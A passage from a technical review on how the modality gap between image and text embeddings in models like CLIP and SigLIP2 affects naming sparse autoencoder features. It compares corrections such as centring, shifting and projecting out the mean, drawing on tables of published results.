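L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i √(z_i² + w_i²)

The penalty is 2λ if the image and caption activate different features, each with strength 1, but about 1.41λ if they both activate the same feature with that strength. The full method also randomly disables some features before the TopK step (20% in the main CLIP experiment). The image and caption get the same mask, so TopK selects from the same remaining features for both.

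| Embeddings | SAE | Images only | Texts only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MSCOCO | Ordinary | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, MSCOCO | Group-sparse, masked | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Ordinary | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Group-sparse, masked | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | Ordinary | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
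| AIMv2, CC3M | Group-sparse, masked | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

On CLIP, the method removed most of the image-only features. On SigLIP2, the number of features active for both modalities more than doubled, but mainly because fewer features were dead. The number of single-modality features fell only from 3,824 to 3,441.

Images can also be classified by comparing their activations with those of the category texts. If the dictionary were completely split between images and texts, these activations would never overlap, and classification would be impossible. On CLIP embeddings of CC3M, ImageNet accuracy rose from 30.3% with the ordinary SAE to 37.3% with the group-sparse one, and CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.2%. The original CLIP embeddings reach 68.6% and 91.6%, so the activations still lack much of the alignment.

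The penalty and the masks may not account for all of the improvement. The group-sparse SAE also has a separate bias for each modality, which can absorb that modality's centroid, whereas the ordinary SAE has one bias for both. Giving the ordinary SAE two biases would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the offset.

### Subtracting one feature at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the SAE chooses its active features. An ordinary encoder scores all features at once. The new encoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that chooses them one by one:

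1. Start with the whole embedding as the residual, r = x.
2. Find the direction d_i that best matches r.
3. Add d_i·r to the activation of feature i, and subtract (d_i·r)d_i from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps.

With the shared dictionary from the first example, a dog photograph first activates m with strength 0.8. This leaves a residual of 0.6a, so the second step activates the dog feature. A dog caption activates n first and then the same dog feature. Costa and colleagues suggest that in real models too, the residual contains more of what images and texts share once the early steps have explained what is specific to the modality. On CLIP's embeddings of MSCOCO, they found that modality scores were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1 than with ordinary SAEs.

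But later results indicate that matching pursuit alone does not reliably produce shared features that align images with texts. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) divided the bridge matrix of a CLIP model into entries that involve at least one shared feature and entries between two single-modality features. With matching pursuit, the first group summed to 0.33 times the second, the lowest ratio of the five standard SAE types tested. The ratio for an ordinary TopK SAE was 1.98. The two studies used different data and measures, so both results can be correct.

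### Assuming equal energy

Dhimoïla and colleagues add a different condition to matching pursuit. They call a feature's average squared activation its energy. Their Iso-Energy Assumption is that a concept shared by images and texts has the same energy in both. To encourage such features, they add a small term to the loss:

L = L_SAE − β · average cos(z, z′)

The average is over matching pairs, and z and z′ are again the activations of an image and its caption. The weight β had almost no effect below 0.0001. Above 0.001, the SAE learned features that were active on every input. Such features raise the cosine without distinguishing one input from another.

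On artificial data that satisfied the assumption, the added term improved the match between the learned and true activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. On data that violated it, the autoencoder scored about 0.8 both with and without the term, so the term did not create false shared features.

The researchers then trained SAEs on a million image-text pairs from LAION for each of six models. They counted a feature as shared if images supplied between 5% and 95% of its energy. This definition is generous, because a feature with 15 times as much energy from images as from texts qualifies, but for most features the share was close to 0%, 50% or 100%. The table shows the share of the bridge matrix that involves a shared feature, calculated from their ratios. It also gives recall@1, the rate at which an image or caption retrieves its partner from 256 candidates, before and after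 removing all single-modality features from the aligned SAE's reconstructions.

| Model | Share, matching pursuit | Share, aligned SAE | Recall@1, all features | Recall@1, shared features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 25% | 81% | 0.882 | 0.760 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61% | 80% | 0.909 | 0.891 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 80% | 94% | 0.952 | 0.933 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% | 94% | 0.964 | 0.964 |
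| SigLIP | 58% | 69% | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| SigLIP2 | 42% | 60% | 0.307 | 0.313 |

Shared features account for most of the alignment, and in five of the six models they are nearly sufficient for retrieval. In the smaller CLIP model, removing the other features lowers recall by 12 percentage points. These results don't fully support the conclusion of Dhimoïla and colleagues that shared features carry the entire alignment signal and that removing the others does not harm performance.

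The share and the recall can differ because the bridge matrix also includes similarity that is the same for matching and mismatched pairs. This similarity raises the average cosine but doesn't help retrieval, which may explain why SigLIP2 loses no recall even though single-modality features account for 40% of its matrix.

The added term also looks less useful when the aligned SAE is compared with ordinary SAEs. In the small CLIP model, removing single-modality features lowered the TopK SAE's recall by only 0.05, less than it lowered the aligned SAE's. With a dictionary eight times as large and 50 active features instead of 20, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE had almost the same ratio (2.71) as the aligned one (2.69). The term clearly corrects a weakness of matching pursuit, but its advantage over other SAEs depends on the settings and the measure.

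### A few features that act as biases

Most of the aligned SAE's features are shared and have moderate energy, but a few single-modality features have very high energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that, within each modality, these high-energy features point in nearly the same direction and are never active together. In the example they show, the average cosine between the high-energy text-only features was 0.96. Together, these text-only features were active on 46% of all embeddings, which is about 92% of the texts, and each of those texts activated exactly one of them.

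These features act as a bias stored in the SAE's dictionary, as we would expect, since the published equations have no separate bias vector. There are several such features instead of one because matching pursuit can learn near-duplicates of a strong direction with little penalty.

Some near-duplicates still have recognisable content. The researchers found an image-only feature for electronic devices, covers and logos, and a text-only feature for news. If we assume that all the text-only directions have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, each has a common part of length 0.98 and an individual part of only 0.2. The common part mainly determines which word is closest to the whole direction, so a feature's name should come from the individual part or from the inputs that activate the feature.

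### Does removing the means remove the gap?

Dhimoïla and colleagues compared dropping single-modality features with three other methods. The first is centring, and the other two centre the embeddings and then add the same vector to all of them. That vector is the midpoint of the two centroids in shifting, Liang and colleagues' method, and a random vector of length 1 in the control.

All methods start from the aligned SAE's reconstructions and use centroids from LAION, even on the other datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud have to move, on average, to form the other. The values below are averages over the six models.

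| Method | LAION: centroid distance | LAION: Wasserstein | LAION: recall@1 | MSCOCO: centroid distance | MSCOCO: Wasserstein | MSCOCO: recall@1 | ImageNet: zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Centring | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Shared features only | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
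| Shifting | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Random vector | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Centring gives the best recall but leaves the image and text distributions largely separate. Keeping only shared features brings them closer and works better than centring on MSCOCO, where the LAION centroids don't fit. The low Wasserstein distances after shifting or adding a random vector are misleading, because the added vector pushes all embeddings into a narrow cone.

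Centring and shifting produce the same centroid distance, so the difference in recall must come from the vector that shifting adds to every embedding. Like the word bias, this vector favours the same texts for every image, although here the rankings are of captions and categories, not of names for features. (Rescaling the embeddings also plays a part.)

A second comparison, on CLIP, tests more directly whether the two distributions merge. It uses a linear classifier and a classifier that measures the distance from each embedding to its tenth nearest image. Chance accuracy is 50% for both.

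| Method | Linear classifier | Nearest-neighbour classifier | RMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 100% | 0.52 |
| Centring | 50% | 99% | 0.45 |
| Removing each modality's component along its own centroid | 50% | 98% | 0.45 |
| Removing the component along Δ | 50% | 89% | 0.45 |
| Removing the coordinates that Schrodi and colleagues identified | 100% | 98% | 0.46 |
| Shared features only | 50% | 63% | 0.41 |

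After centring, no plane separates image embeddings from text embeddings, but an embedding's nearest neighbours still indicate its modality correctly 99% of the time. The remaining difference comes from how each modality varies around its centroid. Dropping single-modality features removes much, but not all, of this variation.

These comparisons cover only what the SAE reconstructs. For the smaller CLIP model, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 60% with the original embeddings and 35% after reconstruction. This drop is far larger than the difference between any two methods compared, so the part of the embeddings that the SAE fails to reconstruct could contain alignment that none of the features show.

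### What follows for names?

An image-only feature may have no good word nearby. Dhimoïla and colleagues show one that responds to badly cropped pictures, and captions seldom mention bad cropping. If no word matches anything specific in such a feature's direction, the word bias alone determines its name.

However, this does not apply to every feature with a modality score near 1, so such a score is a reason to check a feature's name but not enough to reject it. In the ordinary SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues, an image-only dog feature may point in nearly the same direction as its text counterpart, and "dog" may be a fitting name for it. In an aligned SAE, an image-only feature is more likely to represent something specific to images, because shared features should already represent concepts such as dogs.

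It is safer to leave bias features unnamed, at least until their common part is removed. A high cosine does not make a name reliable, because a feature that points exactly along the text centroid would have an average cosine of about 0.71 with texts like the MSCOCO captions. If single words have similar cosines, almost any word would pass Zaigrajew and colleagues' threshold of 0.42, although it would fail their comparison with the second-best word.

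Shared features are the best candidates for names because one can check the names with both images and text. Pictures of violins, captions about violins and the word itself should all activate a feature named "violin". Captions and the word would not activate an image-only feature, even if its name were right. Dhimoïla and colleagues also report that shared directions in the aligned SAE lie roughly at right angles to those of single-modality features. If this makes the mean component α of the shared directions small, it also makes their word bias small.

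The direct evidence about names consists of a few chosen examples in the group-sparse study. In one, which uses the audio model CLAP, the researchers named the features of a group-sparse SAE by direction and called one of them "violin". When they strengthened this feature in the embedding of the prompt "A peaceful song", the best-matching recording changed from one without a violin to one with a violin as the main instrument, so the name was right for music as well as text.

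The other example is the search for features that influence a blonde-hair classifier. With the group-sparse SAE, five of the top seven names contained "blond" or "blonde". The ordinary SAE's top seven included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". However, the ranking used the dot product between each feature's direction and the classifier, not whether the feature was active on the portraits. A correctly named polar bear feature could rank highly because its direction includes pale fur. The classifier also has no intercept, so it can adjust its threshold only through the image mean, and a feature's component along that mean can affect its rank. The group-sparse SAE gave a more useful list, but the ordinary SAE's names may still have been right.

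## Which corrections of the gap help, and when do they fail?

Most corrections of the modality gap were designed for embeddings of images and captions, which are points on the sphere. A decoder direction is a displacement, not a point, so the same correction can give a feature the wrong name. No measurements on feature names are available, so the effect of each correction on a name has to be derived algebraically. Experiments on images and captions can suggest how much that effect matters.

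### Describing an image with a sum of words

The closest precedent for corrected names is SpLiCE, with which Bhalla and colleagues describe an image embedding by a weighted sum of words. Their vocabulary combines 10,000 common single words from the captions of LAION-400M with 5,000 common two-word phrases, and leaves out near-duplicates with a cosine above 0.9. They centre the image x and every word t_j, then rescale both to length 1:

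z = (x − μ_I) / ‖x − μ_I‖

u_j = (t_j − μ_V) / ‖t_j − μ_V‖

Here μ_I is the mean of the MSCOCO training images and μ_V the mean of the vocabulary. They then choose the weights w_j that minimise

‖z − Σ_j w_j u_j‖² + 2λ Σ_j w_j, with every w_j ≥ 0

The penalty λ sets most weights to zero. At the values used, mostly 0.2 to 0.3, between 5 and 20 words keep nonzero weights. The method excludes negative weights because few words have a meaningful opposite. "Night" may be the opposite of "day", but "tiger" has none.

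Without centring, this rule would limit how closely any sum of words could match an image. Suppose every word has a cosine of 0.71 with the text centroid, the average for MSCOCO captions. Any sum with positive weights then also has a cosine of at least 0.71 with the centroid, because the words' components along the centroid add up in full while their other components may partly cancel. An average image has a cosine of only about 0.22 with the text centroid. The angle between the sum and such an image is therefore at least 33°, and their cosine at most 0.84, however well the words describe it.

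Bhalla and colleagues removed their design choices one at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, the cosine between the rebuilt and original embeddings, and how close the chosen words came to the words in human captions. They conclude that centring was necessary for all three. This is good evidence for centring when rebuilding an image embedding from words with positive weights. It does not show that centring improves a feature's name, because naming by direction picks a single word without rebuilding the embedding.

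Even after centring, the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those built from random vectors, although they worked much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues think CLIP also stores properties with little meaning, such as lighting and camera angle, which words do not capture. A decoder direction may likewise have a low cosine similarity with a description that fits it well.

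Naming by direction with centred words is a limiting case of the same regression. If λ exceeds every word's cosine with z, all weights are zero. As λ falls, the word with the highest cosine gets a positive weight first. Another word gets a positive weight only when its dot product with the unexplained part of z reaches λ.

One could therefore run the regression on a decoder direction, after removing its mean component and rescaling it. This might prevent near-duplicate words from causing good names to be rejected, as they did for Zaigrajew and colleagues. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.60 with "blue" and 0.55 with "bleu", the two words have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, and λ is 0.25. "Blue" gets a weight of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, which leaves "bleu" with 0.55 − 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.235. This is below λ, so "blue" is the only name kept. A second word with a different meaning could still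 be added. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed only image embeddings, so it is not yet clear how well this works for features.

### Where should the means come from?

Estimating a centroid takes little data. In *TextME*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) centre each modality on its own mean so that a network trained only on text can also process images, sounds and molecules. They found that 5,000 samples per modality were enough, even without matching pairs. This agrees with a simple estimate that, given the spread Liang and colleagues measured for CLIP's image embeddings, the mean of 5,000 images typically lies about 0.01 from the true centroid.

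Computing the centroids from the wrong kind of data can cause a much larger error. In the comparison of corrections on the aligned SAE, centroids from LAION left a distance of 0.43 between images and texts on MSCOCO. The centroid can vary with the kind of image. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) report that the length of CLIP's image centroid was 0.65 on images from a collection of real and fake news posts, 0.97 on chest X-rays and 0.99 on retinal photographs.

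This affects the likely size of a feature's mean component α. The earlier estimate of 0.12 was based on MSCOCO photographs and assumed an SAE with no bias and 64 equally active features. For chest X-rays, the centroid has a length of 0.97 and the average remainder is only 0.24, so the same calculation gives about 0.45. An SAE trained on a narrow collection of images may therefore need a correction even if a similar SAE trained on web images does not.

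For a decoder direction, m should be computed from the SAE's own training images, with the same preprocessing. The mean of another collection would point in a different direction, so removing it would leave part of the mean component in place. In a narrow collection, m also includes real content, which for chest X-rays is probably what makes an image look like an X-ray. Removing m still makes sense if the name should describe what distinguishes one X-ray from another.

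The natural mean to subtract from word embeddings is the mean of the vocabulary. Which mean one subtracts can change a feature's best word only if one rescales the words afterwards. If single words and captions have different means, subtracting the caption mean leaves the same remainder r in every word, and rescaling divides its contribution, d·r, by a different length for each word.

Centring makes images and texts only partly interchangeable. Hong and colleagues' network kept an average of 89% of the original encoders' performance in classification, but only 65% in retrieval, which depends more on details. If the same holds for features, centring should help more with broad names such as "dog" than with names of breeds. However, their network also maps the embeddings into a language model's space, which may account for some of the loss.

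### What do the corrections do to a decoder direction?

As before, let d = αm + d̃ be a unit-length decoder direction, and let t̃ be a word's embedding minus the text centroid.

**Subtracting the image centroid.** For an image embedding, this removes the mean. For a decoder direction, it gives

d − μ_I = (α − ‖μ_I‖) m + d̃

Subtracting the image mean μ_I from a decoder direction is right only if α, the direction's component along that mean, equals ‖μ_I‖, which is about 0.69 for MSCOCO photographs. If α is zero, subtraction changes it to −0.69, which favours the words least similar to an average image. Suppose the best word has a specific match of 0.30 and an m·t̃ of 0.05, and its rival has 0.28 and −0.05. The best word's score falls to about 0.27, the rival's rises to about 0.31, and the feature gets the wrong name. This mistake is easy to make because the code that centres images would also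 run on decoder directions without an error.

**Projecting out the mean component.** The earlier test for word bias, d′ = d − (d·m)m, also works as a correction because it removes exactly αm. The word embeddings don't need correcting, since their components along m don't affect their dot products with d′. A feature with an α of 0.99 would keep only 14% of its length, so one should look at what activates it before naming it from that remainder.

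Moving all word embeddings towards the images by a multiple of the gap vector Δ, like any shift common to all words, does not change a feature's best word unless the embeddings are also rescaled. It can worsen the search for a word's best feature. Moving the text centroid onto the image centroid changes the offset from d·μ_T to d·μ_I, which equals α‖μ_I‖. For a direction with α = 0.69, the mean component then contributes 0.47 to the offset instead of 0.15, so the search would favour features with a large mean component more strongly than before.

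**Removing the gap direction.** One can project out the direction of Δ instead of m, or project out the few coordinates in which Schrodi and colleagues found most of the gap. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) shows that one direction is nearly enough to describe the offset. Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, the leading principal direction of the combined image and text embeddings contained 94.4% to 99.9% of ‖Δ‖².

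But for naming, Δ is the wrong direction to remove. The averages Liang and colleagues measured give a cosine of about 0.57 between m and Δ, so removing the component along Δ leaves a vector 0.82 times as long as the original mean component. This vector is the same for both centroids, apart from its length, so it does not contribute to the gap, but it can still favour some words over others.

**Matching the spread of each coordinate.** Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, also adjust the standard deviations. They train a captioning system on text alone and later give it images. To make the text embeddings resemble image embeddings, they change each coordinate j to

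t′_j = (t_j − μ_T,j) × σ_I,j / σ_T,j + μ_I,j

where σ_I,j and σ_T,j are the standard deviations of that coordinate over images and texts. They took the image statistics from Flickr30k and the text statistics from about 16 million captions. On MSCOCO, the system scored 79.3 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, without any correction. It scored 102.2 when they corrected only the mean, and 103.4 when they corrected both.

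Most of the gain thus came from shifting the mean, but that gain does not carry over to naming features by direction. The system finds similar captions by Euclidean distance. When caption embeddings have length 1, shifting them all affects the ranking in the same way as shifting the image embedding in the opposite direction, so the closest caption can change. When captions are instead ranked by their dot product with a decoder direction, the shift adds the same amount to every score and the ranking stays the same.

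The adjustment of the spread does carry over. Leaving out the constant μ_I, a word's score becomes

Σ_j d_j (σ_I,j / σ_T,j) t̃_j

so a coordinate counts for more if it varies more among images than among texts. This is risky for CLIP, which has a few coordinates that vary widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.05 for images and 0.01 for texts would count five times as much, although the small differences between words there may be mostly noise. The formula also treats coordinates as independent, which Fonseca and colleagues name as a major limitation.

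Centring the image embeddings before training a new SAE, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do, can avoid most of these problems. The decoder directions then don't have to represent a large centroid, and neither the language model nor the image encoder has to change.

### Adding the feature to a typical image

One could also turn the displacement back into a point by adding the feature direction d, scaled by a strength s, to the SAE's bias b_pre. The resulting vector b_pre + s·d can be centred like an image embedding, but the name then depends on s.

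Without rescaling, the centred vector is (b_pre − μ_I) + s·d. At s = 0 every feature gets the same name, and at a very large s the result is the same as for ordinary naming by direction. In between, the component along m is

sα − (‖μ_I‖ − m·b_pre)

The part in brackets is the share of the centroid that the bias b_pre does not contain. In a real image, all the active features supply it together, but here only one is active, so most of it is missing. For example, if ‖μ_I‖ is 0.69, m·b_pre is 0.50 and α is 0.12, then at a strength of 0.2 the component along m is −0.17, nearly as large as the specific part of 0.20. Relative to the specific part, this word bias is about seven times as strong as in the direction itself, and it has the opposite sign. It would disappear only at a strength of about 1.6.

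Rescaling b_pre + s·d to length 1 before centring creates a different problem, even when the bias equals the centroid and α is zero:

| Strength s | Component along m | Specific part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.36 | 0.95 | −0.38 |
| Very large | −0.69 | 1.00 | −0.69 |

Weakly active features get names that suit the average image, but strongly active ones do not. At very large strengths, b_pre becomes negligible and the result is d − μ_I, the mistake described above. The image mean cancels out only at a strength of about 0.73, where the sum already has length 1.

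Projecting out m is simpler because it doesn't require choosing a strength. The comparison with b_pre + s·d can still help check names if one leaves out the rescaling and uses strengths that occur in real images. A name that changes within this range of strengths is unreliable.

### One correction, three tasks

The same correction can help with one task and harm another. Sharma and Saxena tested four corrections on CLIP and SigLIP, with separate data for estimating the directions and for measuring the results. They used three kinds of task:

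- classifying an image by comparing it with category names
- finding the caption for an image among other captions, or the image for a caption among other images
- finding an item's partner in a collection that mixes images and captions

The table shows the average change from unmodified embeddings. Here v is the leading direction, which contains most of the gap. The last two columns use mean recall and NDCG@10, which range from 0 to 1.

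| Correction | Classification accuracy | Retrieval from one modality | Retrieval from a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean coordinate along v | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Remove the coordinate along v | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Remove the coordinate along v and rescale | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full centroids and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

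In the classification test for the first row, they shifted only the images. Every image moved by the same vector, so each category's score changed by the same amount for every image. Subtracting a fixed vector from every decoder direction affects the words' scores in the same way. The shift changed the chosen category for 27% of the images. It corrected 5.8% of all images and made 7.8% wrong that had been right, so average accuracy fell only slightly. An average score could similarly fail to reveal many changes in feature names.

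Rescaling the texts after the projection, as in the third row, can change which word ranks first. It divides each text's score by the text's remaining length, √(1 − β²), where β is its coordinate along v. With the centroids from MSCOCO, an average caption has a β of about −0.43. If one word has a β of −0.4 and a remaining match of 0.30, and another has a β of −0.5 and a remaining match of 0.29, rescaling raises their scores to 0.327 and 0.335, which puts the second word ahead. When Sharma and Saxena adjusted for these lengths, retrieval recovered 95% of what it had lost. Projecting m out of the decoder direction but not out of the words avoids the problem.

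Finding a word for a feature resembles the first two tasks, because all the candidates are texts. Searching the mixed collection is more like searching a split dictionary for the image feature that matches a word, because text features also compete. Without a correction, the mixed search almost always failed (0.0002), because items of the query's own modality ranked first. Removing v raised the score to 0.216 and full centring to 0.242, while removing random directions had no effect. The task counts only the partner from the other modality as correct, so it shows the gap at its most harmful. This result is still the best reason to centre when searching a split dictionary.

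Centring is less certain to improve classification. Sato and colleagues found that its effect on accuracy ranged from −4.2 points on a flower dataset to +4.1 points on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. With a more general prompt, the gain on EuroSAT was 15.3 points. EuroSAT is also one of Sharma and Saxena's five datasets, so it may account for much of their average gain.

Sharma and Saxena also tried to predict the effects of the corrections on a model with a different architecture, using only its geometry. They correctly predicted whether the correction would help or hurt for 10 of 12 effects, but ranked the corrections correctly for only one of the three tasks. Geometry is therefore a more reliable guide to whether a correction will help than to which correction is best.

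### What happens when the gap closes completely?

Sato and colleagues tested different strengths of the translation on ten image datasets. A small shift slightly improved accuracy on average. At a strength of 1/2, where the centroids coincide before rescaling, accuracy was 15.1 points lower than without a correction. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, accuracy fell by 10.5 points on average and by 22.0 on ImageNet.

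At the best strength for each dataset, the shift corrected 3,487 predictions and made 1,556 correct ones wrong. At the worst strength, it made 33,804 correct predictions wrong, and on average 67% of these were assigned to just five categories per dataset. The word bias from the earlier analysis partly predicted which categories would be these hubs.

Centring also makes the centroids coincide, but with much smaller losses. As in the comparison on the aligned SAE, this is because translation leaves the same vector in every embedding. An image's score with a category includes the term μ_I·t̃. Translation by half of Δ replaces μ_I in this term with the midpoint of the two centroids, while centring removes the term.

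A different approach is to correct for hubs directly. Sato and colleagues tried CSLS, a scoring rule from machine translation, which halved the loss at a strength of 1/2 from 15.1 to 7.4 points. Adapted to naming, the rule would be

score(d, t) = 2 d·t − r(t)

where r(t) is the average cosine between a word and its ten closest decoder directions. (The full rule also subtracts an average for the feature, which is the same for all words.) In the earlier example, "photo" had a cosine of 0.40 with every feature, so r is 0.40 and its score is 0.40. "Dog" had 0.36 with the dog feature and 0 with the others. Its r is 0.036 and its score 0.68, so the dog feature gets the right name.

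The rule does not require a centroid, so it might also reduce hubs with other causes. But it penalises words that correctly describe many features. If ten features respond to dogs, r is high for "dog", and some of them may get a rarer, less accurate word instead.

### Training a model with a smaller gap

Other researchers change the model so that a smaller gap forms in the first place. The simplest way is to raise the temperature during training. Experiments by Mager and colleagues showed that this can nearly close the gap but makes retrieval much worse.

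Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, keep the contrastive loss and add two terms. For N images x_i and their captions y_i, these are

L_align = (1/N) Σ_i ‖x_i − y_i‖²

L_spread = log [ (1/N) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} exp(−2‖c_i − c_j‖²) ]

where c_i is the midpoint between an image and its caption. The first term pulls matching pairs together. Since the average squared distance between pairs includes ‖Δ‖², it penalises the gap directly. On its own, it could make all embeddings collapse to a small region, so the second term pushes the midpoints of different pairs apart.

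Grassucci and colleagues report that this correction improved clustering by several points on V-measure, which compares clusters with the true classes, while retrieval stayed the same or improved slightly. They explain that retrieval depends only on whether the right item ranks first, whereas clustering depends on the distances themselves. With a gap of 0.82, images and captions of the same class lie about 0.41 on either side of their midpoint, which adds about 0.17 to the average squared distance from the cluster's center.

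In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) change the shape of the space instead. They train a small network, an adapter, on top of the unchanged encoders. The adapter's output passes through a softmax, so all coordinates are positive and add up to 1. The similarity of two output vectors p and q is −½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|. They tested this on FLAVA, an image-text model, and on CLAP for audio.

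The distance between the centroids fell by 97% to 99%, but part of the drop comes from the change of scale. A vector of 1,000 equal coordinates that add up to 1 has a length of about 0.03, so the centroids of such vectors must be close together. Gupta and colleagues therefore also divide the distance by the spread within each modality. For comparison, this relative gap is about 1.15 for CLIP, using the averages of Liang and colleagues.

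| FLAVA on MSCOCO | Centroid distance | Relative gap | Text-to-image retrieval | Image-to-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.810 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 0.529 |
| Ordinary two-layer adapter | 0.411 | 0.438 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| Same adapter with softmax | 0.012 | 0.239 | 0.686 | 0.606 |

The adapter with the softmax reduced the centroid distance to about 3% of what it was with the ordinary adapter, but reduced the relative gap only to about 55%. Both adapters improved retrieval over the original model, but the one with the softmax did slightly worse than the ordinary one, so reducing the gap further did not make the model better at matching images and captions in this case.

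Further training does not always produce hubs. Sato and colleagues evaluated CLIPRefine, which continues CLIP's training to reduce the gap. It lowered ‖Δ‖² by 0.177, and the model's predictions remained about as evenly distributed as before. Accuracy still tended to be lower at the training stages where predictions were more concentrated.

None of these methods repairs the names of an existing SAE. If training changes the encoders, the old decoder directions no longer describe the new embeddings, so one has to train a new SAE and name its features again. An adapter is a partial exception, because the embeddings it receives stay the same. If the adapter is a single matrix, one could multiply both the decoder directions and the word embeddings by it before comparing them. This is not possible if the adapter includes a softmax, because the effect of adding a direction then depends on the image.

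### Is it better to leave the gap alone?

A feature with no mean component has no word bias to correct, which is a good argument for leaving the gap alone. Grassucci and colleagues also see little need to close the gap for retrieval, and say that the gap is orthogonal to the directions that carry meaning. If it were exactly orthogonal, Δ·t̃ would be zero for every word and no translation along Δ could change a ranking. But many predictions changed in the experiments of Sharma and Saxena and of Sato and colleagues, so the gap is only approximately orthogonal to those directions.

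Restrepo and colleagues found that partly closing the gap generally worked best. They shifted the embeddings of four models on eight datasets and trained a linear classifier on the image and text embeddings together. Closing the gap completely sometimes gave slightly worse results, especially for medical models on photographs of retinas. They suggest that full closure removes information specific to one modality, but a constant shift removes no information by itself, and a classifier with an intercept can cancel it out. The differences may instead come from the rescaling or from how the classifier was trained, so they are weak evidence about how closing the gap affects feature names.

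Sharma and Saxena also cite a paper by Chowers, Naparstek and colleagues, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, which asks whether the gap is a bug or a feature from the perspective of robustness. For naming by direction, one part of this question has a simple answer. The smallest change to a decoder direction that makes word t₂ overtake word t₁ has the length

(d·t₁ − d·t₂) / ‖t₁ − t₂‖

Closing the gap by shifting all word embeddings by the same vector doesn't change how robust a name is, because the numerator and denominator of the robustness ratio stay the same. Rescaling the embeddings afterwards can change it.

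The losses in classification are also weaker evidence against correcting names than they may seem. CLIP learned to match whole image embeddings with captions, so the term μ_I·t̃ was part of the scores that training optimised, and removing or replacing it may hurt classification. There is no such reason to keep a feature's mean component. Its size depends on how the SAE happened to divide the centroid between its bias and its features, and CLIP never learned to match decoder directions with words.

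It therefore seems best to leave the model unchanged and measure α. If α is small, the name needs no correction for the gap. If it is large, projecting out m is the only correction considered here that removes the feature's own word bias without adding another. But this projection cannot help when images and words vary in different directions. After full centring, Sharma and Saxena could still tell images from texts in 21 of 23 cases.

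| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves | Which use of names it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring the words, no rescaling | The offset d·μ_T | The word bias | Best feature for a word, thresholds |
| Centring the words, with rescaling | The offset and differences in word length | The word bias, now divided by each word's length | All uses |
| Translating the words by Δ, no rescaling | The gap between centroids | An offset of α‖μ_I‖ and the word bias | Best feature for a word, thresholds |
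| Subtracting μ_I from a direction | The mean component only if α = ‖μ_I‖ | Usually a new word bias | All uses, often for the worse |
| Projecting m out of a direction | The mean component and its word bias | The rest of the offset | All uses |
| Projecting Δ out of a direction | The component along the gap | A vector about 0.82 times as long as the mean component | All uses |
| Matching the spread of each coordinate | Differences in spread along the model's axes | The mean component and differences along other axes | All uses |
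| Retraining the encoders | Part or nearly all of the gap | The old SAE and its names | Only names from a new SAE |

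## Can features be named without comparing directions with words?

A feature can be named from its activations, whereas even corrected naming by direction compares its decoder direction with words. The activations show what the feature responds to, whatever the size of its mean component. Several methods name features this way, and one trains the directions to lie close to words from the start. Most of these methods still compare images with texts at some point, so the modality gap can affect that comparison instead.

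### Matching two patterns over the same images

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name the units of any vision network in three steps:

1. CLIP embeds a set of unlabelled images and a vocabulary. The dot products between them fill a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The network under study processes the same images, which gives each unit a list of activations, one per image.
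3. Each unit gets the word whose column best matches its list.

The method doesn't use the unit's direction, so the direction's mean component α has no effect. The unit also doesn't have to be in CLIP's shared space, so the method would have suited the failed attempt described earlier, which trained the SAE on an inner layer.

However, the table compares image embeddings with text embeddings. If x̃_i is the part of image i that differs from the image centroid, each entry is

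x_i·t = μ_I·μ_T + μ_I·t̃ + x̃_i·μ_T + x̃_i·t̃

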